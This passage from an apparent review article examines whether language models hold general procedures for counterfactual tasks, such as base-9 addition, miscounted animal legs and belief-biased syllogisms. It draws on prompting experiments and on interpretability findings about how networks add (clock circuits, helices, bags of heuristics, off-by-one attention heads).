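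Vo and colleagues compared answers from o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by how long the models reasoned. The models gave fewer of the expected wrong answers as their reasoning got longer. Accuracy rose to about 40 percent on some questions and then declined. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, but the models chose how long to reason, so harder pictures could have led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

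People also rely on the usual answer when they have very little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ordinary and altered animals for a fixed time and then let them answer at their own pace. On the altered animals, the results were:

| Viewing time (seconds) | Right answers (%) | Usual-count answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 83 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 94 | 5 |

These people knew how to count legs, but when they saw the animal only briefly, they often gave the number they expected. Their errors are a clear human example of giving a default answer instead of using a known procedure. The comparison with models is only approximate, because a glimpse also limits what a person can see, while a model receives the whole picture however briefly it reasons.

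Asking a model to reason step by step can lower its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that it did so for PaLM-2 on addition in both base 10 and base 16, and for GPT-4 on guitar chords in the standard tuning. They suggest that the instruction may make a simple task seem harder than it is, or that the models had memorized answers without being able to work them out. Either way, we can't conclude that a model lacks a procedure just because more reasoning doesn't improve its accuracy.

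### Naming the conflict first

In a logic problem, "all birds can fly" and "all pigs are birds" imply that all pigs can fly, but a model may reject the conclusion because it's false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy averaged 72 percent when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58 percent when it conflicted with it.

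The standard prompt already told the models to ignore whether the premises were true, and the gap was still 14 points. In one set of problems, adding more steps to the argument did not widen the gap much, so longer deductions are an unlikely cause. But some argument forms with negation had gaps of over 30 points.

Joishy and colleagues then tried a method called Flag and Reason. The model first answers whether the conclusion is factually correct, then gets the logic problem in the next turn. This cut the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

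The effect was largest on syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. The table gives accuracy in percent on syllogisms whose conclusion really does follow:

| Model | Believable, before | Unbelievable, before | Believable, after | Unbelievable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 45.6 |
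| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 76.1 |
| o3-mini | 89.7 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 can't have improved just by saying "yes" more often. That would work on these problems, where the right answer is always "yes", but their accuracy also rose to 99.7 and 98.1 percent on the full set, which includes conclusions that don't follow. The first question contained no instruction in logic, yet it almost eliminated their errors. This is strong evidence that they already had a sound procedure for syllogisms and that common sense had been overriding it.

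The method made Llama 3.1 8B worse on syllogisms. On another set, LogicBench, the model's overall accuracy fell slightly. For conclusions that followed from the premises, its accuracy rose from 58 to 88 percent when they were unbelievable but fell from 63 to 43 percent when they were believable. The model may just have answered the logical question with the opposite of its answer to the factual one, which would produce this pattern without any improvement in reasoning.

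The benefit disappeared when Joishy and colleagues put the factual question in the same prompt as the logic problem. They argue that a separate step helps the model keep its factual knowledge apart from the rules of the problem. Alternatively, the extra question may have had little effect on the models' processing when they could go straight to the problem. A researcher who had tried only the combined prompt could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o lacked a procedure for these syllogisms.

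Joishy and colleagues also replaced the nouns in syllogisms with random strings of letters. Accuracy on these syllogisms was between the scores for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The gap between those two scores therefore overstates how much common sense interferes, as it does in Wu and colleagues' logic problems.

### Worked examples

Worked examples usually give a stronger signal than a warning, but they are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked additions in the prompt before GPT-4 attempted each two-digit sum. The gap shrank as the number of examples grew, then leveled off, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. In bases 11 and 16, GPT-4 did worse with one example than with none, possibly because those bases use letters as digits.

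The examples could have reminded GPT-4 which base to use or taught it something new. Sixteen two-digit sums contain only 32 pairs of digits, so they can't cover all 81 single-digit sums in base 9. GPT-4 could still learn from them when to carry, or pick up a shortcut that works only in the base shown.

The leveling-off is just as ambiguous. GPT-4 may have learned all it could from the examples, or the remaining errors may have been mistakes in carrying out a procedure it already had. Wu and colleagues accept that some prompt might close the gap completely, but they think this is unlikely. GPT-4o's later success in unusual bases doesn't settle whether GPT-4 had the procedure, because a newer model can have one that GPT-4 lacked.

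Vo and colleagues combined examples with a warning in their test of animals with an extra leg. They first showed the model a labeled animal with four legs and another with five. They then described the labels as verified, and finally added a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The results, in percent, were:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1, right | GPT-4.1, usual count | o4-mini, right | o4-mini, usual count |
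|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.5 | 79.7 | 0.2 | 97.3 |
| Two examples | 25.3 | 70.7 | 1.8 | 80.5 |
| Two examples, "verified" | 23.8 | 72.5 | 2.6 | 77.9 |
| The same with the hint | 60.8 | 30.4 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

GPT-4.1 may have repeated the number of legs in the example, even though it looks like it recovered a suppressed ability to count. Of the 91 altered animals, 68 were mammals with five legs, the same number as in the example. A model that used the example as a hint and answered "five" every time would have scored 75 percent without looking at the pictures. Scoring the three-legged birds separately, or giving the same hint with ordinary animals, would show whether GPT-4.1 was counting.

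The hint eliminated most of o4-mini's answers that gave the animal's usual number of legs, but nearly all the answers that replaced them were also wrong. If reliance on the usual number had been the only obstacle, accuracy should have risen much more. The model apparently had trouble counting the legs as well, or it didn't look closely enough to try. Some of its responses also expressed doubt that the labels on the example animals were correct.

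### Visual evidence that models don't use

Researchers can also check whether the information needed for the right answer is inside the model. One way is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a particular fact from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, using 5,598 pictures of mammals with four or five legs.

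On new pictures, a probe of the image-processing part distinguished four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95 percent of the time, and a probe of the last layer of the language part did so 89 percent of the time. The model itself scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the model detected the extra leg but its language part overrode the evidence.

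The probes show that the information reached the last layer, but not that the model had counted the legs. They were trained on thousands of labeled pictures, and the model may never have had similar training. The pictures of five-legged animals had also gone through an extra round of editing, and a probe might have detected other traces of that editing.

A second test suggests that LLaVA-OneVision was bad at counting. When it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual answer, it was right only 66 percent of the time, while the probe of its last layer was perfect. A default prior explains why its errors on animals were almost always "four", but it can't explain the errors on rectangles.

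Alzahrani and colleagues examined attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each part of its input. When Qwen3-VL 8B answered correctly, it gave the counted parts 35 percent more attention than when it answered incorrectly. The difference was 20 percent in Gemma 3 4B. This could mean that more attention leads to better answers, or just that some parts are easier both to find and to count.

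To test the first possibility, the researchers artificially increased attention to the counted parts in 14 models. Right answers rose by an average of 3.3 points and usual-count answers fell by 4.0, so the models had been underusing some of what was in the picture. But the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, so 3.3 points is an optimistic figure. They also had to mark where the parts were, help that a model doesn't normally get.

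A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In an example from Vo and colleagues, the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave high attention to all five rings of an altered Audi logo, but the model answered "four".

### How many prompts have to fail

One successful reminder can show that a model has a procedure, but a failed one may just have been too weak. A rough calculation shows how failures add up. Let r be the chance that a prompt produces a clear recovery if the model has the procedure, and f the chance of an apparent recovery if it doesn't. Each failure multiplies the odds that the procedure exists by (1 − r)/(1 − f). Suppose the odds start out even and f is 5 percent. The number of independent failures needed before absence is at least ten times as likely as presence is then:

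| Chance that each prompt would work (r) | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 60% | 3 |

The warning from Alzahrani and colleagues belongs near the top of the table because it removed so few of the answers that gave the usual count. Failures are also rarely independent. Vo and colleagues' instructions to use only the image, to double-check and to locate each leg are all requests to look more closely, so their weak results are closer to one failure than to three.

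A reminder's failure is most informative when the same reminder has already worked on the same model. The Flag and Reason reminder brought GPT-4o's accuracy to nearly 100 percent on unbelievable syllogisms. On FOLIO, a set of longer problems written as short narratives, it raised accuracy on unbelievable conclusions only from 68 to 72 percent, compared with 90 percent on believable ones. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o had trouble with the reasoning itself. The comparison is imperfect because the believable and unbelievable FOLIO problems were different and may not have been equally hard.

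The case that GPT-4 lacked a procedure for base 9 is weaker. A gap remained when Wu and colleagues used plain prompts, step-by-step prompts and worked examples, which makes a missing procedure somewhat more likely. But these prompting methods are too few, and none simply warned GPT-4 not to answer in base 10, so a missing procedure is not clearly the better explanation.

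## How networks carry out ordinary addition

A model that answers 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base 9 may still have computed all or part of the correct answer, 100, before producing its output. Only examining the model's internal computations can show whether it did.

To recognize those pieces, researchers need to know how networks add, and most of what they know concerns ordinary addition. The models in these studies are transformers, which are networks built in layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and units called neurons transform the information at each position. The numbers these units produce are called *activations*. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, and the token with the highest score is the most likely output.

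### Reading, removing and replacing activations

A tiny hypothetical network adds two-digit numbers using three internal units. For 27 + 62, the first unit holds the last digit of the sum, 9. The second holds the sum's rough size, say 87. The third holds the fact that the sum is odd, which the network does not use. The network outputs the number closest to 87 that ends in 9, which is 89.

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Vo and colleagues used, could tell perfectly from the third unit whether a sum is odd, although the network doesn't use this information. *Ablation* means switching a part off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The network still answers 89 when the third unit is ablated, but ablating the first leaves it with only a rough size for the sum, so it will usually be wrong.

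*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In a run on 31 + 45, the first unit holds 6. If a researcher copies that 6 into the run on 27 + 62, the output changes to 86, the number closest to 87 that ends in 6. Patching therefore shows both that the unit matters and what it contributes.

A probe can show that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may not use that information. Interventions such as ablation or patching can show whether it does. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) could read a circle of the twelve months from activations in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model added months with its base-10 mechanism instead of moving around that circle.

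Either kind of evidence can mislead. A powerful enough probe could compute the sum itself from the two numbers, so researchers prefer very simple probes. Ablation can miss a part that the model uses. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model often has several combinations of mechanisms that are each enough for a task. Removing one combination may then change very little.

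### Addition on a circle

The clearest results come from small networks that learn only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

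The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network used, which amounts to adding angles. On a clock, ten o'clock is 300 degrees from the top and three hours are 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, or one o'clock. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, wa, where w sets how far around the circle each step goes. It combines the values for two numbers using standard trigonometric identities:

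cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For ten o'clock plus three hours, the first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

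One circle is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. The network mainly used five, with w = 2πk/113 and k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps around to 17. With k = 14 alone, 17 scores 1 but 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps on that circle make almost exactly one full turn. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

Interventions confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores considerably raised the network's *loss*, an error score that is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing nearly everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a very different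 kind of network, an image generator trained to do modular addition on pictures of numbers.

### A working method behind memorized answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the method in earlier versions of the network, from before it did well on unseen pairs. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the error that remains when only the five frequencies contribute to the output, so it shows how good the general method is by itself. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network could do from memory. The measures divide training into three phases:

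| Passes through the data | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. In the middle phase, the circuit for adding on circles formed without any visible effect on test results. Training also included weight decay, which steadily reduces connection strengths. This general circuit needs less strength than the memorized answers do, so weight decay eventually removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general algorithm as "heavily hampered" until then by noise from the memorized one.

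This is Millière and Rathkopf's main example of interference, and it shows that a network can contain a general procedure and still answer most questions wrong on a test of it.

Two details limit the comparison with base 9. First, the restricted loss was still falling during clean-up, so the circuit was improving while interference from memorization faded, and the masking may explain only part of the sudden rise. Second, the network had no memorized answer for a pair it had never seen, so its memory added something like noise, whereas a default prior in base 9 favors one particular wrong answer, 89.

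Nanda and colleagues also knew which frequencies to look for because the same network had later mastered the task. Researchers rarely have this advantage with language models. If a model never does well in base 9, they can't use a later, successful version to learn what a partly hidden procedure would look like.

### Several copies of a method in one network

Networks can learn different methods even for a task this simple. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do addition that wraps around at 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version with fixed attention, which kept it from easily multiplying two inputs together, used another method, which they call the Pizza.

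The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a twelve-hour clock, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 all make 2, and their halfway points all lie on the line from one o'clock to seven o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the network finds the line nearest to the halfway point. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then always the center. This happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

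The network ran the same method on several circles at once, which made up for this weakness because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Accuracy was 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4 percent when they kept three.

Millière and Rathkopf also cite this work as evidence that circuits in a fully trained network may interfere with each other. The accuracy figures suggest cooperation more than interference, because each imperfect copy covers cases that another gets wrong. A researcher who isolates one circuit could therefore badly underestimate the network's accuracy.

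The number of methods depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out a single, more abstract algorithm in different ways. A similar question about how to count methods applies to language models, which learn addition from ordinary text along with everything else.

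### A collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Their main example is "226 − 68 =", which Llama 3 8B correctly completes with 158.

Researchers used patching to find which parts of Llama 3 8B mattered for arithmetic. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the middle and later layers used these to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all other activations with their averages, this circuit of heads and neurons kept 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. Linear probes could read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 onward, which suggests that neurons from that layer onward compute it.

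About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for each operation. Many of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when the result left a certain remainder after division by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

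No single rule gives an answer such as 158. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and one that responds to results ending in 8 would reduce them to 158, 168 and 178. Each rule raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most rules or the strongest ones. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

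To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It stayed well above zero because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

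The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Wrong answers involved slightly more of these neurons on average than right ones did, so the model doesn't seem to fail because too few rules apply. When it was wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on average, but this small difference doesn't explain why a particular sum goes wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers to whole problems. They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the rules developed gradually, and removing them ruined accuracy even in the earliest version that could do arithmetic. Pythia therefore shows no sign of the sequence that Nanda and colleagues found, in which a general method replaces memorized answers.

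### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a line with several circles. One part of the activations grows steadily with the number. Other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

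Adding two numbers then means turning the circles, as in the Clock method. For 27 + 62, the circle with period 10 turns by seven tenths of a full turn and then by two tenths, so the answer ends in 9. The circle with period 100 turns by 27 hundredths and then by 62 hundredths, which gives 89.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching GPT-J. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activations with the point on the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the real activations. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

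In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to complete 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly three-quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

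Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons combine the two numbers using the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate this central step. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The claim that these models add by trigonometry is therefore well supported for how they represent numbers, but much less so for how they combine them.

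### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using units that are easier to interpret, called *features*, and traced which features led to the answer.

The model uses two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. Features like the one for 6 and 9 work as entries in the kind of addition table that children learn.

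The researchers then suppressed some of the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the one for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, which fits this pattern less well, since adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit path, so the two paths are at least partly separate.

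Table entries provide an intermediate step that the network needs, because a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" and nothing else in a single step from the separate digits. Whether a feature becomes active depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second pair contains the same four digits as the first.

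The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When the model was asked how it had found 95, its response described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in its activations. A model's later explanation is thus poor evidence of how it produced an immediate answer. Steps written before the answer are different, because the model can use them to produce it.

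The features only approximate the real model. The imitation network left unexplained about 22 percent of the activity it was trained to reproduce, so the researchers may have missed other paths.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same behavior. Nikankin and colleagues would say that a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it responds to one part of a circle with period 10. Both descriptions fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit path and 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

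The trigonometric account still seems incomplete. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to sums that begin with certain digits, which a few circles cannot describe well. The helix also explains addition better than it does multiplication or division. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the contrast between "one algorithm" and "many rules".

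A collection of rules can also look less organized than it is. Earlier researchers thought that small networks used a messy method for modular multiplication, because its frequencies seemed to be spread everywhere. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to a method of analysis suited to addition. A more suitable analysis shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition using a form of logarithm. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own work, because they chose the types of rules by looking for patterns that people can recognize.

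A model that relies on memorized rules can still have an algorithm. Column addition consists of a memorized table of single-digit sums and a way of combining its entries. The important question is whether the combination works for every pair of numbers, including new ones. The experiments can't fully answer this for language models, because they used small numbers that each fit in a single token. A model that reads long numbers in pieces needs some further method for combining them.

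### General over numbers, fixed to base 10

Even if the rules correctly handled every pair of numbers, they might not work in base 9. A method can be *general over inputs*, meaning that it works for all numbers under one assumption, without being *general over assumptions*, meaning that it also works when the assumption changes. Wu and colleagues write a task as f(x, w), where x is the input and w is the assumption. A general procedure for counterfactual tasks must be general over w.

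| Method | Numbers it can add | Assumptions it works under |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to whole sums | Only the stored pairs | Base 10 |
| The circuit found by Nanda and colleagues | All 12,769 pairs | Wrapping around at 113 |
| Rough size combined with last digit | Potentially all two-digit pairs | Base 10 |
| Column addition with the base as an input | All | Any base |

The small network's circuit works only for addition that wraps around at 113, because each step on its circles is a multiple of 1/113 of a turn. However well it handles pairs it didn't see in training, it can't add numbers that wrap around at 59.

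The helix is tied to base 10 in a similar way, since 2, 5, 10 and 100 are natural periods for decimal numerals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found clear peaks in the activations at the first three periods, but included 100 partly because people count in base 10. To get the last digit of 27 + 62 in base 9, a model could use a circle with period 9. Seven ninths of a turn plus two ninths make a full turn, so the last digit is 0. On a circle with period 10, the same digits give 9, the last digit of the default answer.

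Rules about size can also depend on the base, though less obviously, because a quantity is the same in any base. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numerals "150" to "180", but in base 9 the numeral "158" stands for 134. The rule would therefore support wrong answers in base 9 unless another part of the model converted them.

Neither account of ordinary addition therefore settles whether the heuristics-only reading of a gap is right. The "bag of heuristics" describes how models handle different numbers in base 10, so it does not directly support that reading. A trigonometric algorithm with base 10 built in would not count against the reading. A model could also use quick decimal rules for ordinary sums and have a slower method that takes the base as an input. Prompts in base 10 would not require the slower method, so researchers have to examine the model's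 activations while it works under a changed assumption.

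## How language models carry out unfamiliar addition

Researchers have examined how language models do two unfamiliar kinds of addition. In one, the correct answer is always one more than the ordinary sum, and in the other, counting starts again after a fixed point, as it does with months after December. In both cases, the models seem to have computed the ordinary base-10 sum and then adjusted it, which is the default-then-correct procedure.

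### Sums that are one too high

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models worked sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. A model answers 7 if it follows the pattern and 6 if it uses ordinary addition. It has to infer the change from the examples, whereas a base-9 prompt names the base. Ordinary addition gives the wrong answer on every test item.

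Six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on numbers up to 999, all improved as the number of examples grew. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were close to perfect with eight examples. The models can't have copied the answers, because the right answer never appeared among the examples. They are also unlikely to have memorized the answers, since hardly any text contains 3 + 3 = 7.

The researchers then ran Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, on pairs of prompts that differed only in the answers to the examples. One prompt had ordinary answers and the other had answers that were one too high. They patched activations from the ordinary run into the other run and looked for changes that moved the output from 7 back toward 6. The attention heads that had this effect suggest the following sequence:

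1. At the equals sign in an example such as "1 + 1 =", the early layers compute the ordinary sum, 2.
2. The answer in the prompt turns out to be 3. At that position, one group of heads looks back at the equals sign and records the discrepancy.
3. At the last equals sign, after 3 + 3, the early layers again compute the ordinary sum, 6. Another group of heads looks back at the answers in the examples, picks up the discrepancy and adds one.

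A separate check supports this order. Researchers can convert the activations at any layer into scores for possible answers, as if that layer were the last. The scores for the answers 6 and 7 developed similarly under both prompts until about layer 25, then began to differ clearly.

### Six heads that add one

Six attention heads were mostly responsible for the last step. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma got 86 percent of the off-by-one sums right. Switching off these six heads made it give the ordinary sum every time, while switching off six random heads made little difference.

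The researchers disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary run, which could itself have pushed the answer toward 6. But setting the outputs to zero had the same effect, so the rest of the network must have been producing the ordinary sum without the heads.

That result alone doesn't establish a default-then-correct procedure, because a model with a separate method for off-by-one addition might also fall back on ordinary addition if it lost that method. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took the heads' outputs during off-by-one addition and inserted them into prompts without addition, such as "2 = 2" followed by "3 =". The natural continuation is 3, but the inserted outputs raised the score of 4. The heads therefore contribute the operation "add one", which applies to whatever number is already there, rather than the answer to a particular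 sum.

Each head performed only part of this operation. One raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and a third lowered the score of the original number. The full effect appeared when the researchers combined the six heads with three weaker ones.

Four heads in the last two layers had the opposite effect. When the researchers inserted these heads' outputs, the score of 3 rose and the score of 4 fell. This looks like the effect of a default prior, even on a task that Gemma usually gets right. However, Ye, Jia and Ren say they don't fully understand these heads, which may be comparing the two possible answers.

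Their account also leaves out part of the mechanism. When they knocked out all the heads they had not identified, the network kept 78 percent of the shift from 6 toward 7, which left 6 slightly ahead of 7 on average. Keeping six more heads raised this to 89 percent. They did not study the neurons, which may be what changes the number.

Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B had similar groups of heads. In Llama 2, the oldest of the three, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two than adding one, and the model got only 6 percent of single-digit off-by-one sums right.

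### Base 8 as a correction to base 10

Gemma used the same six heads in other tasks that end with a shift, such as giving the letter after the correct answer's letter in a multiple-choice test. It also used them to encode single letters in shift ciphers. It did reasonably well with shifts of up to three letters forward or two back, and with a shift of 13, but not with any other. Its success with 13, like GPT-4's, probably reflects how common rot-13 is.

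Base-8 addition is less obviously a shift. These three sums show how it can become one:

| Sum | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | none |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | add 2 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | add 2 |

In 13 + 35, the right-hand digits add up to eight, which requires a carry in base 8 but not in base 10, so both digits of the answer differ between the two bases.

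In 25 + 16, the right-hand column adds up to eleven, which requires a carry in both bases, so only the last digit differs. The correction for that column is always 10 − B, so it is the same in both sums.

Ye, Jia and Ren showed 32 worked base-8 sums to Gemma without naming the base. They used only sums with two-digit answers, so the left-hand column never needed a correction of its own. A model could therefore get every answer on this test right by adding in base 10, then adding 2 whenever the right-hand digits add up to eight or more.

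They tried 100 prompts for each kind of sum and recorded which digits of the base-10 answer Gemma changed:

| Right-hand digits add up to | Example | Neither digit | Last digit only | First digit only | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 93 (right) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 (right) |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 83 | 14 (right) | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 97, presumably because three answers fit none of the descriptions.

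Of the 200 conflict items, Gemma left the base-10 answer unchanged on 151 and got only 30 right. It did much better on the agreement items in the first row, where the base-10 answer needed no correction.

A single accuracy figure could easily hide this. About 64 percent of two-digit base-8 sums with two-digit answers are agreement items, so a model that ignored the examples and added in base 10 would score about 64 percent on an even sample of these sums. Gemma would score 65 percent on the same sample, given the success rates in the table.

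Gemma's corrections were only partly random. It changed at least one digit of the answer in 7 of the sums that needed no correction and in 32 of those whose right-hand digits added up to 8 or 9. The base-10 answers to the latter sums end in 8 or 9, digits that never occur in the worked examples, which may have been a clue that they needed correcting. But half of the 32 changed answers still ended in 8 or 9, such as 58 for 13 + 35.

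With the six heads switched off, Gemma gave the base-10 answer to all 300 sums. Its correct answers on conflict items therefore depended on the heads that add one in the other task, which suggests that it computed 48 and then corrected it to 50, rather than adding in base 8. However, the researchers traced base-8 addition less closely than off-by-one addition, and they present the correction method as one possible algorithm. Their test also favored this method, because the prompt never named a base and every example fit the rule "add 2 or leave the sum alone". A model told to "add these numbers in base 8" might use a different method.

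### The "add 22" shortcut

In an older experiment, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023, *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*) had GPT-4 write and revise instructions for another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. In one test, GPT-4 was given base-8 sums with their answers but was not told that the base had changed. It wrote a correction rule in plain words: add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both are below 50, or 22 if either is 50 or more.

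The rule sometimes works. For 75 + 7, the ordinary sum is 82, and adding 22 gives 104, the right answer in base 8. Both columns reach eight in this sum, so we must add 2 for the right-hand column and 20 for the left. GPT-4's rule estimates which columns will reach eight from the size of the numbers. It fails on 60 + 16, where neither column reaches eight, and gives 98, which isn't a base-8 numeral.

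A model that followed the rule perfectly would get about 39 percent of all sums of two-digit base-8 numbers right. It would get every agreement item wrong, because the rule always adds something.

When its prompt included this rule, which is a faulty shortcut, text-davinci-003 scored 37 percent. It scored only 17 percent when the prompt told it to actually add in base 8, and 28 percent after GPT-4 improved that instruction.

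The prompt with the shortcut never mentioned base 8, so those correct answers almost certainly came from correcting base-10 sums. A model could score close to 40 percent this way without a general procedure for other bases. The rule would not work in base 7 or base 9, where the corrections are different numbers.

### Counting past December

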